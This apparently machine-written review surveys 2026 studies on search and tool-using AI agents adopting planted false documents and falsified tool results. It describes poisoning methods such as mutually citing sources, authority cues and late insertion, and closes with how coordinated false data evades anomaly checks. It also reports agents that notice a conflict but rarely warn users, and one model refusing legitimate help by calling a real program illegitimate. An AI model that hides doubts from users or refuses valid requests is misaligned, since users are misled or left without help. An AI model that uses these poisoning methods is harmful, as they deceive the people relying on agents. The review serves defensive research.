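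Some of these models may do much worse when they cannot answer from memory. *DRNoise* (2026) describes a test with 100 research tasks in which agents had to combine several records to work out an answer. The researchers left all the true records in place and added one ordinary-looking document that directly stated a wrong answer. Agents could accept this answer in one step instead of taking the many steps needed to find the true one. Of the tasks each model had solved without that document, GPT-5.4 gave the planted answer on 80.4%, Gemini 3.5 Flash on 72.6% and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 98.1%.

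Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 to give the colour code assigned to a made-up item, which it could not know from memory, or abstain. When a tool record stated a false code, the model adopted it in 14 of 24 trials. Without any record of the item, it abstained every time. Bronder repeated the test four days later and got 7 of 24. Since the model had no knowledge to override, adopting the false code was less clearly a mistake than switching from Laika to Albert II. The fall from 14 to 7 also shows that results from a few dozen trials can vary a lot.

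### Noticing an error without correcting it

An agent can repeat a false value even after detecting that something is wrong. In Yang and colleagues' arithmetic test, nearly every model called the code executor more often when it returned false output, as if trying to get a better result. The written reasoning of two Qwen models gives more direct evidence. In runs where these models adopted a small arithmetic error, the reasoning just before the final answer mentioned a conflict 87.9% of the time for Qwen3-30B and 96.0% for Qwen3-235B. It contained the correct number 73.0% and 64.2% of the time, respectively.

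In search, the same two models mentioned a conflict in 49.9% and 59.3% of the runs in which they adopted a plausible value, and mentioned the right answer in 17.6% and 28.5%.

These percentages probably overstate how often the models suspected the tool. A language model did the labelling, and it also counted complaints about rounding or formatting as conflicts. On a sample of search runs, its labels matched the majority of three human readers 87.8% of the time. Two GPT models mentioned a conflict much less often, in 4.1–14.6% of runs, but OpenAI's interface provides only summaries of their reasoning, which may omit doubts.

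The agents rarely told users that they had seen a conflict. Across search and arithmetic, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false content warned that the tool might be unreliable. Most of these warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer 30B, which warned users in about half of the search answers where it adopted a falsehood. Without that model, the rate was 1.5%.

The agents may have treated reporting the tool's output as part of the job, since the arithmetic prompt told them to use the tool to solve the problem. Yang and colleagues also presented the same false numbers in other ways to six of the models. These models adopted the false number 40.2% of the time when it came from the code executor, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied it in the prompt. They could evidently do much of this arithmetic and reject a wrong result. But the two conditions differ in more than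 the source of the number, because a model without the executor has to do the sum itself.

The search results fit this explanation less well. Models adopted the false text 75.4% of the time when it came from the tool and 77.4% when it came from the user. Perhaps this is because a model can check a number by recalculating it but cannot check a fact that way.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured whether models noticed a fault separately from how they responded to it. Six models worked through tasks in simulated services, such as travel booking and file management, while Kraishan introduced one fault into each run. The models treated an explicit error message as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20–60%, in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem 26.8% of the time when there was no fault, so the plausible wrong values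 raised the rate by only about 32 percentage points.

The reasoning models Kraishan tested noticed problems 9.3 points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Overall, they recovered from the faults no more often. These results are hard to reconcile with the clear benefit of reasoning in Yang and colleagues' search test, but the two studies measured different things. Kraishan judged noticing by what the agent said right after the fault, while Yang and colleagues counted false final answers.

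The models' internal activity also differs between true and false results. Yang and colleagues recorded this activity in three open models just after the code executor returned its first result. Using only runs in which the model had accepted the number it saw, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activity, to tell true results from false ones. The probes separated the two groups almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.993, 0.997 and 1.000.

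That does not mean the models recognised the numbers as false, because a probe may detect only that a number is unusual for the problem. Training the probes also required examples labelled true or false, which an agent does not have when it is working. The test covered only arithmetic, where a model can in principle work out the right answer from the question. A model cannot work out a bank account number this way, so the same method might find no difference between a correct number and a plausible false one.

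### Attempted remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent what to do about conflicts. Yang and colleagues tried three separate instructions on six models. The first told the agent to compare the tool return with its own knowledge, the second to make a different kind of check if it found a conflict, and the third to disclose competing claims to the user. In the table, accuracy is measured on runs with true returns, and adoption on runs with plausible or small errors.

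| Tool | Measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Web search | Adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Helper agent | Accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Helper agent | Adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor | Accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor | Adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

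Asking agents to compare reduced adoption most for search and the helper agent, but it also made them less accurate when the tool was right. In search, almost all of this drop came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The other five models' accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Qwen3-30B also received falsified results on only 204 of the 418 questions under this instruction, compared with 381 when told to verify, probably because it answered many questions from memory without searching.

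Asking agents to verify barely reduced their accuracy, and Yang and colleagues consider it the best balance. Even so, adoption of the false answer remained at 70.0% in search. The instruction may work better than this result suggests, because follow-up searches in the experiment returned the same false answer.

A check works much better when the agent can find the true value. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31 mathematics problems and falsified at most one tool result in each run. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Haiku and 81.5% for Sonnet. It returned to 100% for both models when the researchers made them review their work before submitting a final answer. With this review, each model wrongly challenged a true result in only 1 of 31 runs.

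Optional checks helped much less. Accuracy stayed between 79.3% and 84.6% when agents could choose to use a reviewer or checking tool. They called the reviewer in only 7 of 54 runs and the checking tool in 19 of 55. The perfect recovery may not carry over to harder work, because these problems were easy enough to solve without tools and an agent could get the right result by repeating the falsified call.

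Claude Opus 5 behaved differently in a separate run of Bronder's colour-code task that included a reliable checking tool. It used the tool in all 144 conversations and never adopted a false code. It may have done so because it had no other way of knowing the code and the prompt invited it to check. Kraishan added a general reminder to check each result, but this did not change how often agents noticed a fault.

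Labels on the data had little effect. Yang and colleagues marked falsified search results with a source or a reliability rating and told the agents to take it into account. Adoption was 72.4% when the label was Wikipedia and 72.0% when it was Reddit. A rating of "Low" reduced adoption to 70.3%, compared with 74.9% for "High" and 75.4% with no label. Without that instruction, the labels made no clear difference. Every result in a search had the same label, so the agent had no better-rated alternative. The researchers did not test the labels on true results, so the effect of wrongly marking an accurate page as unreliable is unknown.

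Bronder found that Claude Opus 5 still adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials when the tool record was labeled unchecked and carried two caution notices. With the same warnings on a true record, it gave the right code less often, in 3 of 12 trials instead of 11.

Further training did not help much either. Yang and colleagues trained three open models to imitate successful runs by agents using search, including some in which the agent had resisted a false result. After this training, all three models were less accurate when the search returned true results, and two adopted false results more often. GPT-OSS-20B's rate of adopting false results rose from 68.8% to 78.6%.

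Training on pairs of responses, with the one that rejected the false result marked as better, lowered adoption of false results in all three models. Adoption fell most for Qwen3-30B, by 4.7 points, but that model's accuracy also fell by 1.7 points. A method that rewarded correct answers preserved accuracy better but lowered adoption in only one model. The training sets were small, with 258 example runs for imitation and 327 pairs for the preference method, and all the examples came from Qwen. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a developer could achieve with far more data.

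The last remedy, activation steering, changed the model's internal activity directly. For each of three open models, Yang and colleagues calculated the average difference between its activity after a false result and after a true one. They added a multiple of that difference while the model worked, to push it towards treating a result as false. At a low strength, Qwen3-30B's adoption of small arithmetic errors fell from 58% to 45%, and its accuracy rose from 23% to 29% when the tool returned false results, with no loss when the results were true. At the highest strength, adoption fell to 3%, but the model got only 10% of problems right even with a working tool.

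The same steering didn't help Gemma 4 31B. At the low strength, its adoption fell only from 28% to 25%, while its accuracy with false returns dropped from 17% to 7%. Steering it in the opposite direction, which should have made it more trusting, raised its accuracy to as much as 36%. This means the calculated difference doesn't simply represent distrust of the tool in that model.

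## What makes a false source convincing, and does further research correct it?

An agent that cannot check a claim against its model's own knowledge has to judge the claim by the document it came from. An attacker can therefore leave a false claim unchanged and vary the apparent publisher, the writing style, the number of other pages that agree, or when the agent finds it. In experiments from 2026, each of these affected at least some agents, though the results conflict on whether planting more documents helps. Further research by the agent corrects some errors, but agents often stop too early or keep a false conclusion after seeing evidence against it.

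### The same claim in three kinds of page

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested how agents respond to invented brands of consumer goods such as sunscreen, power banks and children's shoes. Their benchmark, HAE-GEO, is a closed collection of 72,039 real web pages, to which they added 770 false pages promoting 154 brands that do not exist. They prepared three versions of the false pages, with the same brands, claims and number of pages in each:

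- a bare assertion, typically in a personal or community post with little support
- the same claim in a natural context, such as a buying guide or review that also contains some true information
- the same claim with apparent corroboration from ratings, certifications, test reports and user feedback, spread over several kinds of page, much like the fake reviews behind the Apollo-9.

Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi-K3, answered the same 120 questions in Chinese with each version. Half the questions asked for a recommendation or comparison, and half asked the agent to verify something, such as whether a brand of power bank was reliable. A search returned only titles, addresses and dates, so the agent had to open a page to read it. The agent had up to ten rounds of searching and reading before it had to answer. Each model ran with an ordinary prompt and with a cautionary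 one, which warned of disguised advertising and told the agent to look for independent sources on unfamiliar brands.

Bi and colleagues counted an endorsement whenever the final answer presented an invented brand positively, even as "worth considering". They included only runs in which the agent had seen the brand on a false page. Only 64 of the 120 questions involved an invented brand, so they had about 60 runs per model for each version. They counted a verification only if the agent searched for independent information about the brand and then opened a new page that the attacker had not written.

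| | Bare assertion | Natural context | Apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed, ordinary prompt (simple average of the ten models) | 43.4% | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Endorsed, cautionary prompt | 28.6% | 36.3% | 38.6% |
| Verified, cautionary prompt | 17.1% | 17.1% | 17.2% |

With the cautionary prompt, agents checked the more elaborate third version as often as the first, but they changed their minds less, and endorsement was ten percentage points higher. They also became worse at explaining what was wrong with the evidence. A judge model, GPT-5.5, scored their explanations from 0 to 2, and the average with the ordinary prompt fell from 1.02 for bare assertions to 0.33 for apparent corroboration.

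Bi and colleagues tried to observe the changes of mind directly by counting how often an agent that had accepted an invented brand dropped it after finding independent evidence. With the cautionary prompt, agents dropped the brand in 9 of 11 such runs (81.8%) for bare assertions, and in 6 of 9 and 2 of 3 (both 66.7%) for the other two versions. These are far too few runs to establish a decline.

They are also too few to explain a ten-point rise across roughly 600 runs per version. In more than four-fifths of runs, the agent never obtained independent evidence, so many of the extra endorsements probably came from agents that found the better pages sufficient. The labels have problems too. In one printed example, the software recorded an agent as having accepted a brand because the agent had criticized a web page for repeatedly recommending it.

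With the cautionary prompt, only five of the ten models endorsed more brands at each step. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose most steeply, from 35.5% to 60.3%. Kimi-K3, GPT-5.6-sol and GLM-5.2 each did worst when the claim appeared in a natural context. GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B endorsed slightly fewer brands at each step, although Qwen3.8-27B's total drop, from 25.0% to 23.4%, is about one answer. Some signs of credibility can make agents more suspicious, as often happened when early drafts of the corroborated pages repeated words such as "official" and "certified".

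### Authority and style

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied a document's apparent publisher and its style separately. They took 100 research tasks from an existing benchmark and gave each a false conclusion, which people confirmed to be false using authoritative sources. Their system, MisKnow-Agent, then wrote documents supporting these conclusions. The documents took the form of papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts, and named institutions of high, medium or low standing as their publishers. After screening, 5,933 documents remained.

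In one task, the question was how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The false documents described a new setting in a chemistry program that solves the problem automatically. They cited a made-up survey in which 92% of research groups had already adopted the setting.

Zhu and colleagues ran the tasks on two open research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed the conclusion, not if it merely mentioned it. On average, 54.7% of reports adopted the false conclusion when a document was planted. None did without one, so the systems would not have made these mistakes anyway.

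The next table compares kinds of planted document, with up to three per run. It includes Google's Gemini Deep Research, which Zhu and colleagues tested separately.

| Apparent publisher and style | Open systems (average) | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High authority, paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium authority, paper | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low authority, paper | 46.2% | 8% |
| High authority, blog | 53.0% | 41% |
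| High authority, news article | 44.0% | 34% |
| High authority, social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

In the open systems, style had a larger effect than authority. The gap between a paper and a post was 23.5 points, compared with 14.8 points between high and low authority. Part of the style effect may come from content, because a paper has room for methods and figures that a short post leaves out. Gemini responded much more strongly to authority. But Zhu and colleagues could not alter its search results, so they supplied the documents through its interface for local sources. Gemini may treat such files differently from pages it finds itself.

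In the open systems, most of the authority effect came from raising a false source's authority from low to medium. Going from medium to high added only about 3 points. *DRNoise* reports a similar pattern for GPT-5.4 on tasks that the agent had solved when no false document was present. The agent gave the planted answer on 54.3% of these tasks when it came from a hedged, anonymous forum post, 84.0% when it came from a trade publication's review and 82.7% when it came from an official audit report. It seems that a false source mainly has to avoid looking disreputable, so a forger may gain little by imitating a national regulator instead of an ordinary trade magazine.

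Yang and colleagues found that source labels made almost no difference, which seems to conflict with these results. However, Yang and colleagues' agents had no better-labelled result to prefer, while the other two experiments included genuine documents as well as false ones.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested the simplest form of that choice by showing 13 older open models two conflicting facts about a fictional person, place or product, each attributed to a different source. Eleven models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users. This preference is generally reasonable, but an attacker can exploit it by making a false document look institutional.

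A false document's position in the search results had little effect. Zhu and colleagues found average adoption of 66.2% when the false documents came first and 64.5% when they came last. The agents received about ten results at a time and apparently considered most of them, so moving a suspect page to the bottom would offer little protection.

### Do more false documents help the attacker?

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced up to three of the ten search results with material promoting an invented product or service. On average, the agents recommended it 13.4% of the time, with rates ranging from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

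This average is low partly because it covers six kinds of attack, and three of them almost never worked. Those three hid text in a page's code or put the claim only in the short search extract. The other three used visible, ordinary-looking sources:

| Planted sources | Average success, 13 models |
|---|---|
| One source that looks institutional | 14.2% |
| Three apparently independent sources | 24.8% |
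| Three sources that cite one another | 37.2% |

Even among the hidden attacks, false facts could work better than instructions. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the product in 2.3% of cases when Chen and colleagues hid an instruction in a page's code, and in 18.2% when they hid a made-up research finding in the same places.

They then varied the number of planted sources for Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate was 39% with one source, 55% with two apparently independent sources and 77% with three. Repeating a single source two or three times made almost no difference, even though the copies pushed just as many genuine results off the list. This rules out the displacement of genuine results as the explanation for the higher success rates.

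In Zhu and colleagues' open systems, extra documents raised average adoption very little, from 54.7% with one document to 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. None of the six combinations of system and model showed a steady rise. In Gemini Deep Research, however, adoption rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three and then levelled off.

At least three explanations could reconcile these findings. The effect may be specific to Google's systems, since both of the clear increases come from them and Chen and colleagues varied the number of sources for only one model. The tasks may also matter, because a single detailed paper may be enough to settle a technical question, whereas a careful shopper would want more than one review of an unknown antivirus program. The variety of planted sources may matter too. Chen and colleagues combined an institutional report, a news article and a forum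 thread, while Zhu and colleagues' documents for each task were all papers giving the same figures. No experiment here separates these explanations. Bi and colleagues' results don't help, because they kept the number of false pages constant.

The results on repetition also conflict. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one. Copies had no effect on Gemini 3 Flash, however. Schuster and colleagues tested older models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, which had to pick one of two answers in the main tests. Newer models may be better at discounting exact copies, but they can still mistake three pages by one author for three separate sources.

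DeepSeek V4 Flash's results in three of these studies varied greatly with the task. It recommended the false product in 20.1% of Chen and colleagues' attacks and endorsed invented brands in 36–44% of Bi and colleagues' runs with the ordinary prompt. Its rate in *DRNoise* was 98.1%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters most, which is true within their experiment, but a model's rate in one experiment is a poor guide to its rate in another.

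### When the false document arrives

Zhu and colleagues also varied when the false documents entered the research. Average adoption was 40.5% when they appeared in the first search, 44.2% when they could appear in later searches, and 85.5% when they appeared in the last search before the system wrote its report. In this last condition, adoption was at least 77% for every combination of system and model.

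This pattern may show that further research corrects errors, since an agent that meets a falsehood early has more time to find evidence against it. But early material can also drop out of a report because the system condensed its notes, not because it judged the material false. WebThinker compresses what it reads much more than DeerFlow does. Its adoption rate was far lower than DeerFlow's when the false documents came first (27.7% compared with 53.3%), but slightly higher when they came last (87.7% compared with 83.3%). If WebThinker were better at recognizing false documents, it should have kept some advantage when they came last. Its early advantage therefore probably comes partly from losing early material, which would remove true evidence just as readily.

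How Zhu and colleagues inserted the documents may also explain part of the difference. They attached the documents directly to the last set of results just before the agent began writing, so the agent always received them. Midway through the research, a document appeared only if it matched one of the agent's searches. This difference in method does not affect the comparison with the first search, because they inserted the documents directly there too.

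Whether a document reaches the agent at all can account for large differences between systems, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with fictional products. Zhu and colleagues split the adoption rate in the same way, into retrieval and adoption after retrieval. For the model Intern-S1-Pro, the figures were

$$\text{WebThinker: } 0.720 \times 0.764 \approx 0.55, \qquad \text{DeerFlow: } 0.940 \times 0.809 \approx 0.76$$

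WebThinker was safer with this model mainly because it found the false documents less often, which accounts for most of the 21-point gap.

### When the agent stops looking

A false document can also lead an agent to stop researching early. In *DRNoise*, the planted document reduced GPT-5.4's average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5. The agent still found at least one true record in all 100 tasks, but it found enough of them to work out the right answer in only 16, compared with 45 without the false document.

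*DRNoise* includes a simple model of this. Suppose that refuting the false claim takes $m$ more steps of research, and that before each step the agent has a probability $s$ of stopping and accepting the claim. If every completed step succeeds and the agent always answers correctly after a refutation, then

$$\Pr[\text{false answer}] = 1 - (1 - s)^m$$

If the agent has a 20% chance of stopping at each of four steps, it gives the false answer 59% of the time, even though it could find the true one. A larger search budget would not help, because the agent stops before using it. The formula describes an idealized agent, and nobody has estimated $s$ or $m$ for a real one. But it shows how a small tendency to accept a ready-made answer can produce a high error rate on long tasks.

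Bi and colleagues' finding of a constant verification rate is compatible with this, because they compared more and less persuasive versions of the false pages, whereas *DRNoise* compared having a false document with having none. An agent may search less once it has found any direct answer, regardless of how well supported that answer seems.

More searching can help. Bi and colleagues compared their usual set-up, in which the agent could keep searching and choose which pages to open, with one in which it made a single search, received the full text of the top pages and had to answer immediately. With both models they tested, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, the agent endorsed fewer invented brands in the usual set-up, but it was not reliably better at saying what was wrong with the false evidence.

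The number of searches an agent makes is, by itself, a poor predictor of whether it resists false sources. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro made 4.9 searches per question and recommended the false product in 9.1% of attacks. GPT-5.4-mini made 1.4 searches and recommended it in 0.8%, apparently because it relied more on knowledge from training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 2.3 searches, often flagged the planted pages as seemingly coordinated, and answered from the remaining sources.

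Discussion with other agents may not correct the error either. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of agents that exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a shared collection of web pages. Some agents were instructed to promote a fabricated claim, and the others could accept it, reject it or remain uncertain. After the promoters fell silent, acceptance among the others barely declined. The promoters' articles were still online, and agents that had accepted the claim kept publishing their own. In this situation, an agent that does further research will mostly find the same false claim repeated on more pages.

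### Judging a document false and still using it

The most puzzling result in Zhu and colleagues' experiment is that research systems adopted false conclusions from documents their own models had already judged false. Before the main test, five models with web search checked every document, and the researchers kept only those that all five judged false. Three of these models then ran DeerFlow and WebThinker. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the three, 60% of WebThinker's reports and 65% of DeerFlow's adopted the false conclusions.

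The difference probably lies in the task. A checker is asked whether one document's central claim is true, and it searches for evidence on that point. A research agent is trying to answer the user's question, and a document that answers it looks like progress. Nothing requires the agent to check whether the document is genuine. Notes and drafts can then hide that the claim rests on one source. The invoice agent could have the same problem. It might well say no if asked directly whether a letter proves that a supplier has changed banks, and still pay the new account while working through forty bills.

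*DRNoise* provides some support for this explanation. In a single baseline run, GPT-5.4 answered only 12 of the 100 tasks correctly when it had to search and the false document was present. When the researchers gave it all the true records directly, along with the false document, it answered 91 correctly, so it could evidently weigh the evidence once it had all of it. However, in two of three runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer even though its searches had already returned records that refuted it.

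The selection process kept only documents that every checker had rejected, so it didn't measure how often the same checkers would reject a true document. A checker that called every unfamiliar claim false would have passed this test, so the result doesn't show that the models knew the documents were false. Running the same check on everything an agent reads might therefore also remove a good deal of true information.

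### Warnings, reasoning and second checks

The cautionary prompt in Bi and colleagues' experiment reduced endorsement by about 12 to 15 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Kimi-K3's endorsement rate for bare assertions fell from 37.5% to 10.9%, while GPT-5.6-sol's stayed at 33.3%.

Reasoning at length before acting also helped. Bi and colleagues tested two models with and without it and averaged the results over the three versions of the false pages.

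| Model | Prompt | Endorsed, reasoning off | Endorsed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | Ordinary | 47.8% | 38.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | Cautionary | 30.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Ordinary | 50.3% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Cautionary | 43.3% | 23.5% |

This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that the reasoning versions of two Qwen models adopted fewer false search results.

The cautionary prompt added an average of 1.8 searches or page views per question and increased the amount of text processed by 24.5% (52.0% for Claude Opus 4.8). The judge model also rated the answers of all ten models as less useful, although the drop was at most 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 2. A company might accept these drawbacks for large purchases but not for every question about everyday items such as toothpaste.

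Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. One added an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until reliable evidence supported it. The other had a second agent, running on the same model, check the finished report claim by claim. Without a defence, adoption was between 60% and 76%, depending on the model. The instruction lowered it to 37–57% and the second agent to 20–58%.

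Using both defences worked best for two of the three models, and the lowest adoption rate was 15%. But for Intern-S1-Pro, adoption was 62% with both, compared with 57% for the instruction alone and 58% for the second agent alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the second agent, which searched the same collection, found the false documents again and took them as confirmation. With 100 tasks, a difference of four or five reports could also be due to chance.

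Chen and colleagues tested a similar instruction on three models. It reduced the attacks' overall success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. But it did not protect Gemini against sources that cited one another, where the rate went from 65.9% to 68.2%. The instruction required two or three independent sources before the model accepted a claim, and this attack appears to supply them.

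Specific instructions can work better than general ones. In *DRNoise*, a general reminder to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100, while instructions that distinguished summaries from the underlying records raised it to 64–67. Those instructions were written for this attack, so the higher scores are closer to an upper limit than to what a developer could expect against an unknown one.

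Asking an agent to review its own answer is less promising. Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of answers about consumer technology from 0 to 1. For answers that recommended the false product, the model that wrote the answer gave an average rating of 0.61, while a separate model that did not know about the attack gave 0.30. Counting only outright recommendations also understates the attack's effect. When three sources cited one another, 15.0% of the answers that Chen and colleagues scored as resisting the attack had still moved noticeably towards the false claim.

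A model can also be too suspicious. Chen and colleagues asked two of their most resistant models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real program for running AI agents. When the search results contained three sources promoting a fictional add-on, GPT-5.4-mini recommended installing it in all 10 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. But Claude gave no useful answer in any of the 10 cases where the search results were all genuine. In eight of them, it denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were legitimate.

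## Why is plausible false data hard to detect?

An agent that rejects every unfamiliar claim avoids some false data but also rejects true data, as happened when Claude Sonnet 4.6 denied that OpenClaw was legitimate. An anomaly detector is meant to flag only data that differs from what honest sources normally produce. Plausible false data differs very little, so a detector that catches much of it will usually flag a lot of honest data too. With numbers, one can calculate how little evidence a small falsehood leaves. Text is harder to analyse this way, but tests of detectors on poisoned documents show a similar pattern.

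### One noisy reading

Suppose the invoice agent also pays a supplier for flour by weight, using a delivery record that lists the weight of each sack. The true weights follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 50 kg and a standard deviation of 0.5 kg. The agent raises an alarm if a recorded weight is more than three standard deviations from the average, either below 48.5 kg or above 51.5 kg. About one in 370 accurate records triggers this alarm.

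Now suppose the supplier adds the same amount to every recorded weight, so that the company pays for flour it never receives.

| Amount added | In standard deviations | Records that trigger the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.27% |
| 0.5 kg | 1 | 2.3% |
| 1 kg | 2 | 15.9% |
| 1.5 kg | 3 | 50.0% |
| 3 kg | 6 | 99.9% |

The alarm almost never misses a record with 3 kg added, because the corruption is obvious. It misses almost 98% of records with 0.5 kg added, because nearly all the resulting weights are plausible for a correctly recorded sack.

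A stricter alarm would catch more of the false records, but it would also flag many unaltered ones. If the agent flagged every weight more than one standard deviation from the average, it would catch 52% of the records inflated by 0.5 kg and wrongly flag 32% of the unaltered ones.

### Why small falsehoods leave so little evidence

A better rule doesn't help much either. A record's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the record is if the supplier has inflated it than if it is honest. *Stealth Data Injection Attacks with Sparsity Constraints* (Ye, Esnaola and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard result that flagging records with a high likelihood ratio misses the fewest false ones for any given false alarm rate. Here, that means flagging only heavy sacks, since the supplier gains nothing by understating a weight. With the false alarm rate kept at 0.27%, this rule catches 3.7% of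 records inflated by 0.5 kg, compared with 2.3% for a rule that also flags light sacks. No rule that checks records one at a time can catch more at that false alarm rate.

The average evidence in a false record has a simple formula. Let $x$ be the difference between a recorded weight and the honest average, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\delta$ the amount the supplier adds. For a normal distribution, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

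$$\log \frac{\text{probability of } x \text{ if inflated}}{\text{probability of } x \text{ if honest}} = \frac{x^2 - (x-\delta)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2\delta x - \delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

In the inflated records, $x$ averages $\delta$. Substituting this gives the average evidence per record:

$$D = \frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This average is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when false and honest data have the same distribution, and it grows as the two distributions become less alike. Researchers use it to measure how well an attack is hidden because it determines how quickly the best possible test becomes reliable as data accumulates (Fang and Zhu, 2020, *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks*).

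Adding 3 kg gives a $D$ of 18, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 66 million. Adding 0.5 kg gives a $D$ of 0.5 and a ratio of only 1.6, and adding 0.25 kg gives a $D$ of 0.125 and a ratio of 1.1.

Because the formula squares the shift, a lie half as large does half the damage per sack but leaves only a quarter of the evidence. A patient supplier can exploit this by stealing the same total amount of flour in steps half as large, which takes twice as many sacks but leaves half as much evidence in total.

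An attacker can also increase a falsehood gradually. In *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, Dong and Teixeira (2026) show that if the first false reading contains a fraction $\beta$ of the eventual shift, it provides only $\beta^2$ times as much evidence as the full shift would. In one simulation, of a six-room building, the first false temperature readings were off by 1% of the full shift, so they provided one ten-thousandth of the evidence.

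### When repetition exposes the falsehood

Evidence from independent records adds up. If the supplier inflates 36 sacks by 0.5 kg each, each sack contributes 0.5 to the evidence, for a total of 36 × 0.5 = 18, the same as for a single sack inflated by 3 kg. The agent can use this evidence by averaging the weights. Random differences between sacks partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the average is only $0.5/\sqrt{36}$, or about 0.083 kg. The extra 0.5 kg is six of these standard deviations, and an alarm set at three catches it 99.9% of the time. If the supplier adds 0.25 kg instead, the agent needs 144 sacks to detect it as reliably.

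This only works if the agent has a trusted baseline, such as weights that the company measured itself. If the supplier has overstated the weight of every delivery from the start and the agent learned from those records, it will treat 50.5 kg as the normal weight of a sack. More records will increase its confidence in the wrong figure.

A slightly wrong baseline also increases false alarms. Dong and Teixeira compared a standard detector with one they had designed for the attacks that are hardest to detect, setting both to a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The standard detector took an average of 43.7 time steps to raise the alarm, and the new one took 25.0. But when the detectors' model of the building was off by up to 20%, the false alarm rate rose to 4% for the standard detector and 8% for the new one.

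Many false facts appear only once. A forged bank letter, for example, contains one account number, and the thief needs the agent to believe it only once. Account numbers also have no meaningful average or standard deviation, so a wrong one is no further from normal than the right one.

### False data that agrees with itself

Redundant data can also reveal a false value, because that value may contradict the others. Power companies have relied on this for decades. Suppose two power lines join into a third, and meters on the three lines read 100, 50 and 150 megawatts. If someone changes the first reading to 120, the first two no longer add up to the third, and the control centre knows that something is wrong. If the attacker also changes the third reading to 170, the readings add up again.

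Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same trick works on a whole grid. A control centre wants to know the state of the grid, $x$, which it works out from the meter readings, $z$. In a simplified model of the grid, the two are related by

$$z = Hx + e$$

where $e$ is random meter error and $H$ is a matrix giving the reading that each meter should show for any state. In the example, $x$ consists of the flows on the first two lines, and

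$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The control centre finds the state $\hat{x}$ that best fits the readings, then calculates the residual, $\lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert$, which is the overall distance between the readings and the values $\hat{x}$ predicts. If the residual is above a threshold, the centre concludes that some readings are bad. For readings of 120, 50 and 150, the best fit is 113.3 and 43.3 on the first two lines, which predicts 156.7 on the third. Every reading is 6.7 away from its predicted value, so the residual is about 11.5. The test reveals a problem here, but it can't identify the false meter, because all three readings are equally far off.

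Now suppose that the attacker adds $a = Hc$ to the readings, where $c$ is any change to the state. The control centre's best estimate moves from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x} + c$, and the new residual is

$$\lVert (z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) \rVert = \lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert$$

The residual is the same as before the attack, whatever the size of $c$. In the example, $c$ is (20, 0), so $Hc$ adds 20 to the first and third meters and nothing to the second. A single inflated sack weight is hard to detect only if the inflation is small, but a coordinated falsehood can be any size and still pass this test.

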